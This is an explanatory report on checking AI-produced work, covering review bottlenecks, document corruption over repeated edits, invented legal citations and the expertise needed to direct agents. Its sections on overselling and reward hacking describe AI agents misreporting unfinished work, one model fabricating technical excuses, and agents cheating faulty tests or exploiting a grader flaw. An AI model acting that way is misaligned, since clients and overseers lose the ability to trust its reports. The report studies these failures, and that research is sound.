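In an article that the Kansas Press Association republished as *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh discusses the *verification burden*, the time and mental energy people spend checking whether AI output is accurate and appropriate. Several of Feigh's points suggest that R and d are harder to determine than the formula implies. People usually know when they have finished writing something, but checking has no obvious stopping point because they don't know whether the work contains an error, or where. The formula also counts one review per attempt, but people who find an error have to correct it and check again.

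Feigh also points out that checking feels unproductive when the automation is usually right, and that people may gradually become less vigilant. The detection rate may therefore fall as the success rate rises. Suppose a new model raises w from 0.85 to 0.95, and the reviewers' detection rate falls from 90% to 70% because they now seldom find anything. The firm saves time, since the gain rises from 2.4 to 3.2, but the share of bad deliverables sent to clients stays at 1.5% (0.15 × 0.1 before, 0.05 × 0.3 now).

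Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe a more gradual decline in checking, in which overloaded expert reviewers resign and firms may replace them with junior colleagues who trust AI more and sign off its work quickly. In both cases, people spend less time on each task and probably catch a smaller share of errors.

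People can also misjudge the time. Feigh cites a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the 19% is weak evidence about current ones, but the developers' mistake is a good reason to measure T with a clock instead of asking the people who did the work. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, a news report about Feigh's article, concludes that AI is more trouble than it's worth. Feigh's own claim is narrower, and the article cautions that the studies do not establish a universal verification "tax". Such a tax is unlikely under the formula, because the burden depends on how long the task takes to do and to check.

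### A company that doubled its code changes

The formula assumes an expert is available whenever a deliverable arrives. If an AI system succeeds on 85% of a firm's 100 GDPval tasks, experts would need about 182 hours to review the deliverables and 101 hours to redo the failures, compared with 673 hours to do all the tasks by hand. The AI system could produce all 100 deliverables in under eight hours, even one at a time. If the firm then gives it more tasks without adding reviewers, the deliverables will pile up, or people will review them less.

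In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of code changes merged into the company's software per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Developers don't seem to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces, because the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

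Some of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, whether or not they used the AI tools. He and colleagues compared developers with others at the company in the same months, and estimate that a developer's own use of AI raised output about 1.5-fold. They place the full effect of AI between that and the observed 2.1-fold increase. The company was unusually favourable for AI, with no limit on spending and a lot of new code. In older parts of its software, the gain was small and could have been due to chance.

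Reviewers could not keep up with the number of changes, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 39% of changes at first and 21% by the end. Because the total also grew, the number of changes with no human review rose ninefold. For every 100 changes in the earlier period, 11 had no human review. By April 2026 there were 310 changes for every earlier 100, and about 99 of them had none.

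Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. The AI tools may have written good code and caught most of the mistakes in it, so that the missing human reviews would have found little. Or the detection rate may have fallen, leaving many errors undiscovered. The revert rate can't show which explanation is right, because it counts only the mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. It misses security holes that no attacker has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

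Monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure works out to roughly $19 per code change, whereas a GPT-5 attempt at a GDPval task costs less than a dollar.

### More code than finished software

Code changes are an intermediate product, and AI tools increase them more than they increase published software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Commits, which are saved batches of code changes, rose by up to 180%. The number of projects the developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the versions they published for use, rose by 30%. The release figure excludes autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves, so it is fairer to compare it with the rise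 in commits without those agents, which was about 140%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which AI output is worth something only once a person has reviewed it. If AI produces an amount a and people put in review effort h, the usable amount is

min(a, φh),

where φ is how much AI output one unit of effort can clear. When a is already larger than φh, producing more adds nothing. The usable code then needs further human effort at each later stage, and they estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for this effort (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). To illustrate, take a stage at which 1% more code would at first yield 0.5% more output. Doubling the code raises that stage's output by about 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%, if human effort stays the same.

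Review is only part of that human effort, which also includes design, coordination and deciding what to publish. The results don't show how much of the shortfall is due to checking. An increase in software also doesn't necessarily mean an increase in useful software. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

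Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, provide more direct evidence about review, from work records at 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes. The number of tasks the firms finished and put into use did not rise significantly, and the estimates suggest that an increase of more than 12% is unlikely. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision. In the formula, R went up and w probably went down.

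The two sets of results may not conflict, because Chen and Stratton counted finished tasks and He and colleagues counted code changes. The company that doubled its code changes might have finished few additional tasks. The number of changes per developer that added features did grow about 2.1-fold, which suggests that at least some of the extra work was useful. But He and colleagues identified those changes largely from their titles, and had no task-tracker records showing what the new code accomplished.

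## What goes wrong when nobody checks

He and colleagues could count only the mistakes that somebody had noticed and undone. Counting the rest requires knowing exactly what the finished work should contain. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, introduces a document-editing test where this is known. In the test, DELEGATE-52, an AI model edits the same document 20 times and nobody reviews it in between. The best models in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average.

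### Edits that should cancel out

DELEGATE-52 consists of reversible edits. One of its documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. A model splits the ledger into a separate file for each expense category. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the merged ledger has the same content as the original. Laban and colleagues call such a pair of edits a round trip. They ran ten round trips in a row, so that damage from one carried over to the next, and compared the document with the original after each.

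The documents come from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes. Each is real, contains 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and has 5 to 10 pairs of edits. The model also receives distractor files on the same topic that are irrelevant to the edits. For the ledger, these include the organisation's policy on reimbursing expenses.

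Laban and colleagues scored the results with a program they wrote for each domain, which extracts a document's content and compares it with the original. For recipes, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not. A 25% loss therefore means a drop of 25 points on a scale like this, not the loss of a quarter of the words.

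A model could get full marks by returning every document unchanged, so Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 edits. It classified 93.8% as carrying out the instruction at least partly, and about one edit in six as carrying out only part of it. A partial edit is probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

All 19 models damaged the documents. Scores after 20 edits ranged from 10% for GPT-5 Nano to 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the average loss was 50%. The main exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly. Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it scores at least 98% after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro met this standard in 11 of the 52 domains.

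The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered content that stayed in place. A bookkeeper may well notice that a ledger has 40 entries instead of 60, but a ledger with 60 entries and three wrong amounts looks fine at a glance. The best models did less damage, but a larger share of it was easy to miss.

### Longer documents, longer jobs and irrelevant files

Laban and colleagues varied the conditions to see what made the damage worse. These are GPT-5.4's scores:

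| Condition | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| No distractor files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| With tools | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| Documents of 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Documents of 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

The two rows on document size come from a separate experiment, so they are comparable only with each other. Distractor files lowered GPT-5.4's score by less than half a point after two edits and by more than six points after 20. A firm that tested the model on only a couple of edits would conclude that irrelevant files in the folder do no harm. In a longer experiment, GPT-5.4's score continued to fall, from about 73% after 20 edits to 59% after 100, although the decline slowed.

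Four models that Laban and colleagues tested with tools for reading files, writing files and running code scored six points lower on average than they did without them. This is surprising, because tools should let a model change only the relevant lines. In the standard test, it has to write out the whole edited document, which gives it many chances to change something by accident. With tools, the models had to process two to five times as much text, and they still usually wrote out files instead of editing them with code. The set-up was basic, and Laban and colleagues leave open whether a better one would help.

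### Why a spot check can mislead

If the damage were even, each edit would destroy the same fraction r of the remaining content. A 25% loss over 20 edits would then mean

(1 − r)²⁰ = 0.75, so r = 1 − 0.75^(1/20) ≈ 1.4%.

A manager who checked the document after two edits would find about 2.8% of it damaged and could work out that the final version would be unacceptable.

About 80% of the total damage came from critical failures, which Laban and colleagues defined as round trips that lowered a document's score by at least 10 points. A document would come through many round trips almost intact, then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single one.

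With GPT-5.4, 13.9% of runs had a critical failure within the first two edits and 55.2% had one within 20. A manager who checked after two edits would therefore find no critical failure in about 86 of 100 runs, but about 41 of those 86 would have one later. Even with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the test, about a third of the runs that started well had a critical failure by the end. A clean early check is some evidence that the model understands the task, but it doesn't justify skipping the final check. Keeping a copy of the original makes that final check easier, because some things should survive any edit, such as the total of a ledger that an agent has rearranged.

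### What the test doesn't measure

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published after the paper drew wide attention, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of one pattern of work, long chains of edits with little human checking. The test doesn't measure whether the models completed their tasks or would have satisfied users, and Microsoft does not present it as an argument against using AI at work. According to the note, the loss for strong models was roughly 19% to 34%, but less than 1% for Python.

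According to the note, commercial products can reduce the damage with verification loops, specialised tools and human oversight. That is plausible, but the paper includes no tests of such products, so it gives no estimate of how much they help. Most of these remedies are also forms of checking. The result still applies to someone who pastes a document into a chatbot, asks for one change after another and never compares the versions.

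Nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for the models of late 2026. These models probably do better than earlier ones, since OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7% (GPT-4o) to 71.5% (GPT-5.4) in 16 months. Other tests suggest that the problem remains. *WordEval* (November 2026) tests edits to Microsoft Word files. Claude Opus 5 failed 83 tasks. In 24 of these it submitted nothing, which any client would notice. In the other 59 it submitted a valid Word file containing an error, most often the right object with the wrong setting, such as footnotes in the wrong numbering format. In five of the 59, the main error was a misplaced or unrequested change. GPT-5.6 failed more visibly, with a missing or invalid file in 18.4% of all tasks.

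*DocOps* (2026), another test of document work, found that agents often make locally plausible edits but lose track of the document as a whole. For instance, they leave pages in the wrong order or damage a spreadsheet's formulas while changing its contents. A reviewer who checks only the paragraph or cell that was supposed to change will miss this damage.

### Reports that oversell the work

People normally use the quality of the writing as a clue to the quality of the work. A colleague who hasn't understood a contract will usually write a muddled memo about it. Language models write fluently whether or not the content is right, so with them good writing is a much weaker clue. The agent's own account of what it did could make up for this if it were reliable.

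In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to reproduce a published paper's experiments and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. It tended to skip the trickier parts, where it wasn't obvious whether the work was complete. The reports contained long lists of accomplishments, sometimes with check marks. Any omission the model did mention might appear in a section on limitations, in words that didn't make clear that it had left something out.

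Greenblatt places the problem mainly in tasks that are large, hard to check with software, and unlike ordinary programming, and suggests that training causes it. Developers reward a model for work that graders like, so if the graders can't tell whether a hard part is missing, the model learns to leave it out and sound confident. On this view, the overselling need not be deliberate, and it would be worst on the tasks where the client most needs an honest report.

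It takes a few seconds to ask the model whether it completed the full instructions, and Greenblatt found that it would typically answer at once that it hadn't. Having another AI model review the work also helped, though some reviewers accepted the misleading reports as true.

The essay describes one person's experience, mostly with two models from one company, and gives no count of how often the problem occurred. Greenblatt also acknowledges an unusual use of AI, running agents for a long time on very difficult tasks, and expects people who work closely with an AI on ordinary programming to see much less overselling. Epoch AI also found that models overstated their results when writing up their research, which provides some independent support. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where even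 experts disagree about what is good.

Forum replies to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* mostly accept these observations and argue about what they mean. An employee of an AI company agreed that the behaviour was real, and more common than they had thought, but felt that the essay left out the good news. A few years earlier, many researchers had feared that models this capable would scheme against their developers or strategically hide their mistakes. Overselling seemed less alarming to the employee because it came from crude habits picked up in training, which are easier to detect and mainly make the AI less useful. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, but had never thought scheming likely at this level of ability and so found its absence less reassuring.

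Both sides of this exchange thought that an agent generally gives an honest answer when a client asks it a direct question. Another commenter cited a counterexample that Anthropic had reported, in which Claude Mythos Preview never started part of a job. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model made up technical details and said that checking would cause further delay. The commenters disagreed about whether the final version of the model still behaved this way. So asking the agent is worth the few seconds it takes, but a client with a lot at stake should also open the files.

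### Shortcuts that spread from agent to agent

In the previous section's calculations, a bad deliverable that slipped through did not affect later ones. It may affect them when agents can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied *reward hacking*, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. If a test expects 7 as the sum of 2 and 4, correct code fails it. An agent can still pass by adding a line that returns 7 whenever the inputs are 2 and 4. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

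In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code, with labels showing whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one line in the teams' instructions saying that the system would accept any code that passed the tests agents could see. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

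Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that then saw it cheated. They may have learned from it how to pass the test. Warnings worked well only if they came before the system accepted a cheat. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

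Cheating could also carry over to other work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the code of six neighbours, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

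All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. About 80% of the 20,111 agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result doesn't justify trusting every Claude model. The experiments also don't show whether honest mistakes, like the wrong column in the furniture forecast, spread the same way.

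A similar outbreak happened at Google DeepMind, though nobody had planted the cheat. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, 100 agents working together on 71 open mathematical problems correctly solved 37 in just under an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader and recorded it in the shared library. Within 27 minutes, the group had used the flaw to get the other 34 marked as solved. Anyone who looked only at the final score would have seen 71 out of 71, although only 37 of the solutions were correct.

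### Workslop

When people pass on AI work without checking it, the recipient has to check it. The *Harvard Business Review* article *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer et al., 2025) uses the word *workslop* for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. The furniture manager saves an afternoon by forwarding the agent's forecast without opening it, but the buyer who receives it has to discover that the figures don't match last year's revenue, find out why, and ask for a new forecast or make one.

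The coaching company BetterUp and researchers at Stanford University surveyed 1,150 full-time employees in the United States for the article. About 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took them almost two hours to deal with. Niederhoffer and colleagues put the cost of this time at $186 a month for each affected employee. If 41% of employees are affected, a company with 10,000 employees loses about $9 million a year (10,000 × 0.41 × $186 × 12).

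That estimate is rough. Respondents judged for themselves whether AI had produced the work, and they estimated the lost hours from memory. The survey also has no figure for how much poor work colleagues sent each other before chatbots existed. The $9 million doesn't subtract the time that senders saved, on bad work or on good. BetterUp sells services to employers who worry about such problems, which is another reason for caution. On the senders' side, Lockey and Gillespie found that most employees who use AI have relied on unchecked output. This makes the recipients' complaints more believable, though it doesn't show how much of the unchecked work was bad.

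Workslop is also easy for a firm to overlook. If each employee records their own hours, the sender logs a task finished in minutes, and the recipient logs two hours on what looks like an unrelated task.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Unchecked work sometimes reaches a paying client. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The report, which the department published in 2025, cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on welfare law, noticed the errors. One reference credited a law professor at the same university with a book she never wrote.

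In October 2025, Deloitte produced a corrected version, in which it disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The firm did not publicly confirm that the model had caused the errors, although language models are well known for inventing references.

Somebody at Deloitte could have caught the errors by looking up every reference in a library catalogue and searching the judgment for the quoted words. A junior employee with no knowledge of welfare law could have done this in perhaps a day or two. Rudge's expertise made the check faster, because a specialist who has never heard of a colleague's book has reason to doubt that it exists.

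Deloitte refunded the final instalment of its fee, and Australian taxpayers paid the rest. The department said that the report's findings and recommendations were unchanged. If so, the sources removed from the report can't have been supporting the recommendations. Checking whether the recommendations are sound would mean examining the system itself, which takes far more work than looking up references.

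### Invented cases in court

Courts have the longest public record of unchecked AI work because judges put their complaints in writing. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, collects these decisions in a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody relied on material invented by AI, apart from a few cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The legal technology company Vaquill reports that the database contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States.

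The number has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 9 June 2026 there were 1,598, according to American Legal Blogger, which also reports about eight new cases a day. The totals imply a lower rate, between five and six a day in the first half of the year and about five a day since. The share of filings that contain invented cases is unknown, because nobody knows how many people use AI to write filings or how many inventions go unnoticed. Lawyers were involved in only 496 of the 1,598 cases. Many of the others presumably came from people who represented themselves and had no legal training.

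Invented citations can be convincing. Cronkite News (2025) describes a brief in an Arizona appeal over a refused Social Security claim. The brief cited nonexistent cases, such as Brown v. Colvin and Wofford v. Berryhill, and gave them case numbers and the initials of real judges on that court. In August 2025 Judge Alison Bachus found that 12 of the 19 cases in the brief were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported" and sanctioned the lawyer.

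As with Deloitte's references, a search would have exposed the cases that don't exist. But the database also records subtler errors. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, lists false quotations from real cases, misrepresentations of what the courts decided in them, and references to cases that other courts have since overturned. A text search can catch a false quotation if the lawyer has a copy of the judgment, but somebody has to read and understand the judgment to catch a misrepresentation.

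Lawyers can't leave this check to specialised software. Such tools retrieve real legal documents before they answer, which should make invention less likely. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which they still gave hallucinated answers at rates of 17% to 33%, and gives a 2026 federal appeals decision, *United States v. Farris*, as an example. As in Arizona, lawyers need to look up each authority in a source other than the tool's own answer. The library also mentions a 2026 court rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited.

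Lawyers who don't check AI-drafted filings usually pay modest penalties. In *Mortazavi v. Booz Allen Hamilton*, a California case from October 2024, a lawyer admitted using AI to draft a motion without independently verifying the citations. Charlotin records that the court imposed a $2,500 sanction and required the lawyer to report it to the state bar. American Legal Blogger puts the total of such penalties in US courts in the first quarter of 2026 at just over $145,000, which is less than a large firm might charge for one lawsuit.

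This total leaves out the harm to other people. Opposing lawyers and court staff spend hours looking for cases that don't exist, and judges complained to Bloomberg Government that the issue distracts them from the merits. Clients may lose the most. The person in Arizona who had been refused Social Security went to court with a brief in which at most seven of the 19 cases cited were any use.

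## Who should direct the work: the effect of domain knowledge

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that people who know a subject get better work out of an AI system than people who don't. This is expected, because subject knowledge helps people decide what to ask for. A junior employee can find out whether a court case exists, but asking for the right argument takes some knowledge of law. The advantage is often smaller than specialists might expect, though, and on some tasks it disappears.

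### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

The largest study is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026). It covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used the coding agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions by people rated intermediate or higher.

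Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or the other way round. Nobody tested the users or asked about their background. The rating applies to the task, not the person's career. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python is an expert if they can say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong at the end of the month. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language is a beginner.

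Claude also judged from the transcript whether users had achieved what they set out to do. Verified success required hard evidence too, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request, or the user's confirmation. Many sessions that go well leave no such evidence, so the 85% of novice sessions without verified success were not all failures. By Claude's judgment alone, novices achieved at least partial success in 77% of sessions, compared with 91–92% for people rated intermediate or higher. Novices therefore failed between two and three times as often.

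Expertise also helped when a session ran into trouble, such as errors or repeated attempts at the same thing. Novices still reached verified success in 4% of these sessions, and experts in 15%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of them, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

Occupation made much less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers slightly outperformed it. Claude seems to have supplied most of the programming knowledge, while users still had to understand the problem. A working knowledge was usually enough, since most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels.

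These findings are correlations. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separated software workers from others, so experts' choice of easier tasks is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But experts may also be more patient or keep their files in better order. A more serious problem is that Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. If a user asks Claude to run the tests, the user looks more expert and, if the tests pass, the transcript also contains concrete evidence of success. If the user runs the same tests alone after the session, neither rating reflects it. The figures for partial success are less affected because they don't require concrete evidence, although Claude still judged them from the same transcript.

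Anthropic also can't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. It sells Claude Code, so it benefits if people believe that workers in every occupation can program with it.

### Planning and writing an article at IG

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at IG Group, a British financial trading firm, that compared employees whose jobs were more or less closely related to the task. The researchers asked them to plan an article for the company's website and then write it, and randomly chose who could use the firm's AI tool. The 78 participants were 12 web analysts, who write such articles as part of their job, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technologists, such as software developers and data scientists (Rand, 2026, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*).

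Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives these average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Group | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

In planning, AI eliminated a gap of about 0.8 points. In writing, it brought the marketing specialists level with the web analysts but left the technologists more than half a point behind. The technologists wrote no better with AI than without it, scoring about 3.4 either way. Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point at which AI stops closing the gap the "GenAI wall".

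*Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), co-written by one of the study's researchers, explains the result using interviews with the participants. The technologists treated the article like technical documentation. They cut promotional language from the AI's draft, shortened it below the length that does well in search engines, and deleted the lines inviting readers to take the next step. One data scientist, unsure what the AI's opening hooks were for, "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" Other technologists pasted in the AI's suggestions unchanged. The marketing specialists had no experience writing such articles either, but they knew what a good one looked like.

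The experiment assigned AI access at random, but not occupation, so the technologists may have been weaker writers or less interested in the task. The web analysts' averages also rest on very few people, since only some of the 12 had AI. The experiment dates from 2024, and Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as AI improves. Some employers might not mind the lower quality, because writing took 22 minutes with AI instead of 87, and losing half a point may be acceptable on a page that few people read.

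### A dataset with no record of who left

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) looked much more closely at how people direct an agent. They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do the same data-science task with the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The group included five each of data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers. Ma and colleagues used participants' ratings of their own data-science experience to class eight as experts (the five data scientists, two product managers and an engineer) and 12 as novices.

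The company had used the task to test job applicants, who had several days for it and no AI. The participants had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave the company, using data on working habits such as hours in meetings. They had to present it as a notebook, a document that combines code, output and explanation. The task was difficult because no column in the data showed who had left. The brief stated this and said that dealing with it was part of the task.

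A prediction program learns from past examples, so it needs records of employees already labeled "left" or "stayed". Without real labels, the agent tended to invent a rule based on the columns it had, label every employee by it, and then train a model to predict those labels from the same columns. This mistake is called *label leakage* because the answer has leaked into the data the model predicts from.

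Suppose the agent decides that anyone who works more than 10 hours a week outside office hours has left:

| Employee | Hours outside office time | Invented label | Model's prediction | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | left | left | stayed |
| Ben | 12 | left | left | left |
| Chloe | 11 | left | left | stayed |
| Dev | 6 | stayed | stayed | stayed |
| Ella | 4 | stayed | stayed | left |
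| Finn | 2 | stayed | stayed | stayed |

The model only has to recover the 10-hour rule, so its predictions always match the invented labels and the notebook reports 100% accuracy. The last column isn't in the data. Compared with what really happened, the model is right about three of the six employees, while guessing that everyone would stay would be right about four.

Testing a model on people it hasn't seen, the usual guard against inflated results, doesn't help here because the agent labels the new people by the same rule. When Ma and colleagues gave the agent only the brief, it reported accuracy of about 90% or more in its notebooks. Someone who knows the subject has reason to distrust such a figure, because people leave jobs over pay, illness or a partner's move, and little of that shows up in meeting hours.

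### Finished notebooks and sound ones

Two members of the research team with data-science expertise graded the notebooks for completeness and validity. Completeness covered the four things the brief asked for: a recommended method, working code, example output and a discussion of what real use would require. Validity covered how the notebook handled the missing label and whether the model and its evaluation were sound. Ma and colleagues also asked participants afterwards about their own work, such as what the labels were based on, and scored the answers as a measure of understanding.

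| Average score | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | about 44% | about 58% |
| Validity | 59% | 50% |
| Understanding | 51% | 22% |

(Ma and colleagues report that novices' notebooks were 14.6% more complete. Their other averages imply the two figures in the table, so the gap is in percentage points.)

Fifteen notebooks contained a trained model, and 11 of these had label leakage: four of the six by experts and seven of the nine by novices. If one more expert had made the mistake, the experts would have had the higher rate. None of the 11 participants noticed the leakage. Only two participants recognised or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists. Expertise did not reliably prevent an error that the agent makes by default. An AI model that gave the notebooks preliminary grades also missed some of the leakage, and the human graders had to correct its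 grades.

The averages don't show how widely understanding varied among the experts. Some had the highest scores in the study, while no novice scored above 60%. But three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who handed the task to several subagents and ran out of time before reading their output. Expertise helped people understand the work only if they took part in it.

Participants who kept more decisions for themselves understood the result better (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match), but they worked more slowly and finished less of the task (−0.59). At one extreme, a designer sent the agent two prompts, one of which was the whole brief, and submitted a complete notebook without being able to explain any of it. At the other, a data scientist understood everything but finished an eighth of the task.

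A manager might well prefer the designer's notebook, but it is more dangerous than the one that is seven-eighths missing. The manager could decide to fund the product based on the designer's meaningless accuracy figure, a mistake nobody would make with the incomplete notebook.

Trust in AI did not predict quality. Participants who said beforehand that they trusted AI and were comfortable delegating to it felt more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied, but the graders found their notebooks no more complete or valid. A colleague's confidence in an AI-made report is therefore weak evidence that the report is sound. The experts also tended to trust AI more than the novices did, and only one expert was sceptical, so the effects of trust and expertise are hard to separate in a sample this small.

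With 20 people from one company, a nine-point gap in validity could easily be due to chance. Participants rated their own expertise, and there was only one task. The 30-minute limit also penalised careful work. Given several days, the experts might have finished their notebooks, or the novices might have learned enough to find the leakage. Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. Most of the notebooks that contained a model looked finished but were wrong, and the participants who made them didn't know. This is the firmest finding because it doesn't depend on comparing the two groups.

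### Bug reports to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. From 2019 it paid rewards, known as bug bounties, to people who reported vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could exploit. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, describes what happened next in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, on the blog daniel.haxx.se. For years, more than 15% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in reports that AI had written and that they had not checked.

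Three or four members of a seven-person security team spent half an hour to three hours each on every report. Even at the low end, 1.5 hours per report, the team spent about 10 hours for every real vulnerability when 15% of reports were genuine, and 30 hours when 5% were. Some of the worst reports took the longest because they looked professional. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one from May 2025 about a flaw in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. It included a demonstration and output from a fabricated debugging session, and the function that supposedly contained the flaw did not exist. Anyone familiar with the code could have discovered this by searching for the function's name.

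The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. By then, people using AI had also sent it some of its most useful reports. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the team a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI tool called ZeroPath. According to Stenberg's posts about AI on daniel.haxx.se, this first list led to about 50 bug fixes and contained very few complete false alarms. In the same month, Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle used its AI tools to find a real vulnerability. In a talk that Brockmeier reports, Stenberg attributed the difference to the people using AI. He said that those who don't verify what it finds get "really stupid things", while clever people with good tools do well. But Rogers and Fort also had specialised tools that most of the other reporters probably lacked, so their knowledge may not fully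 explain their results.

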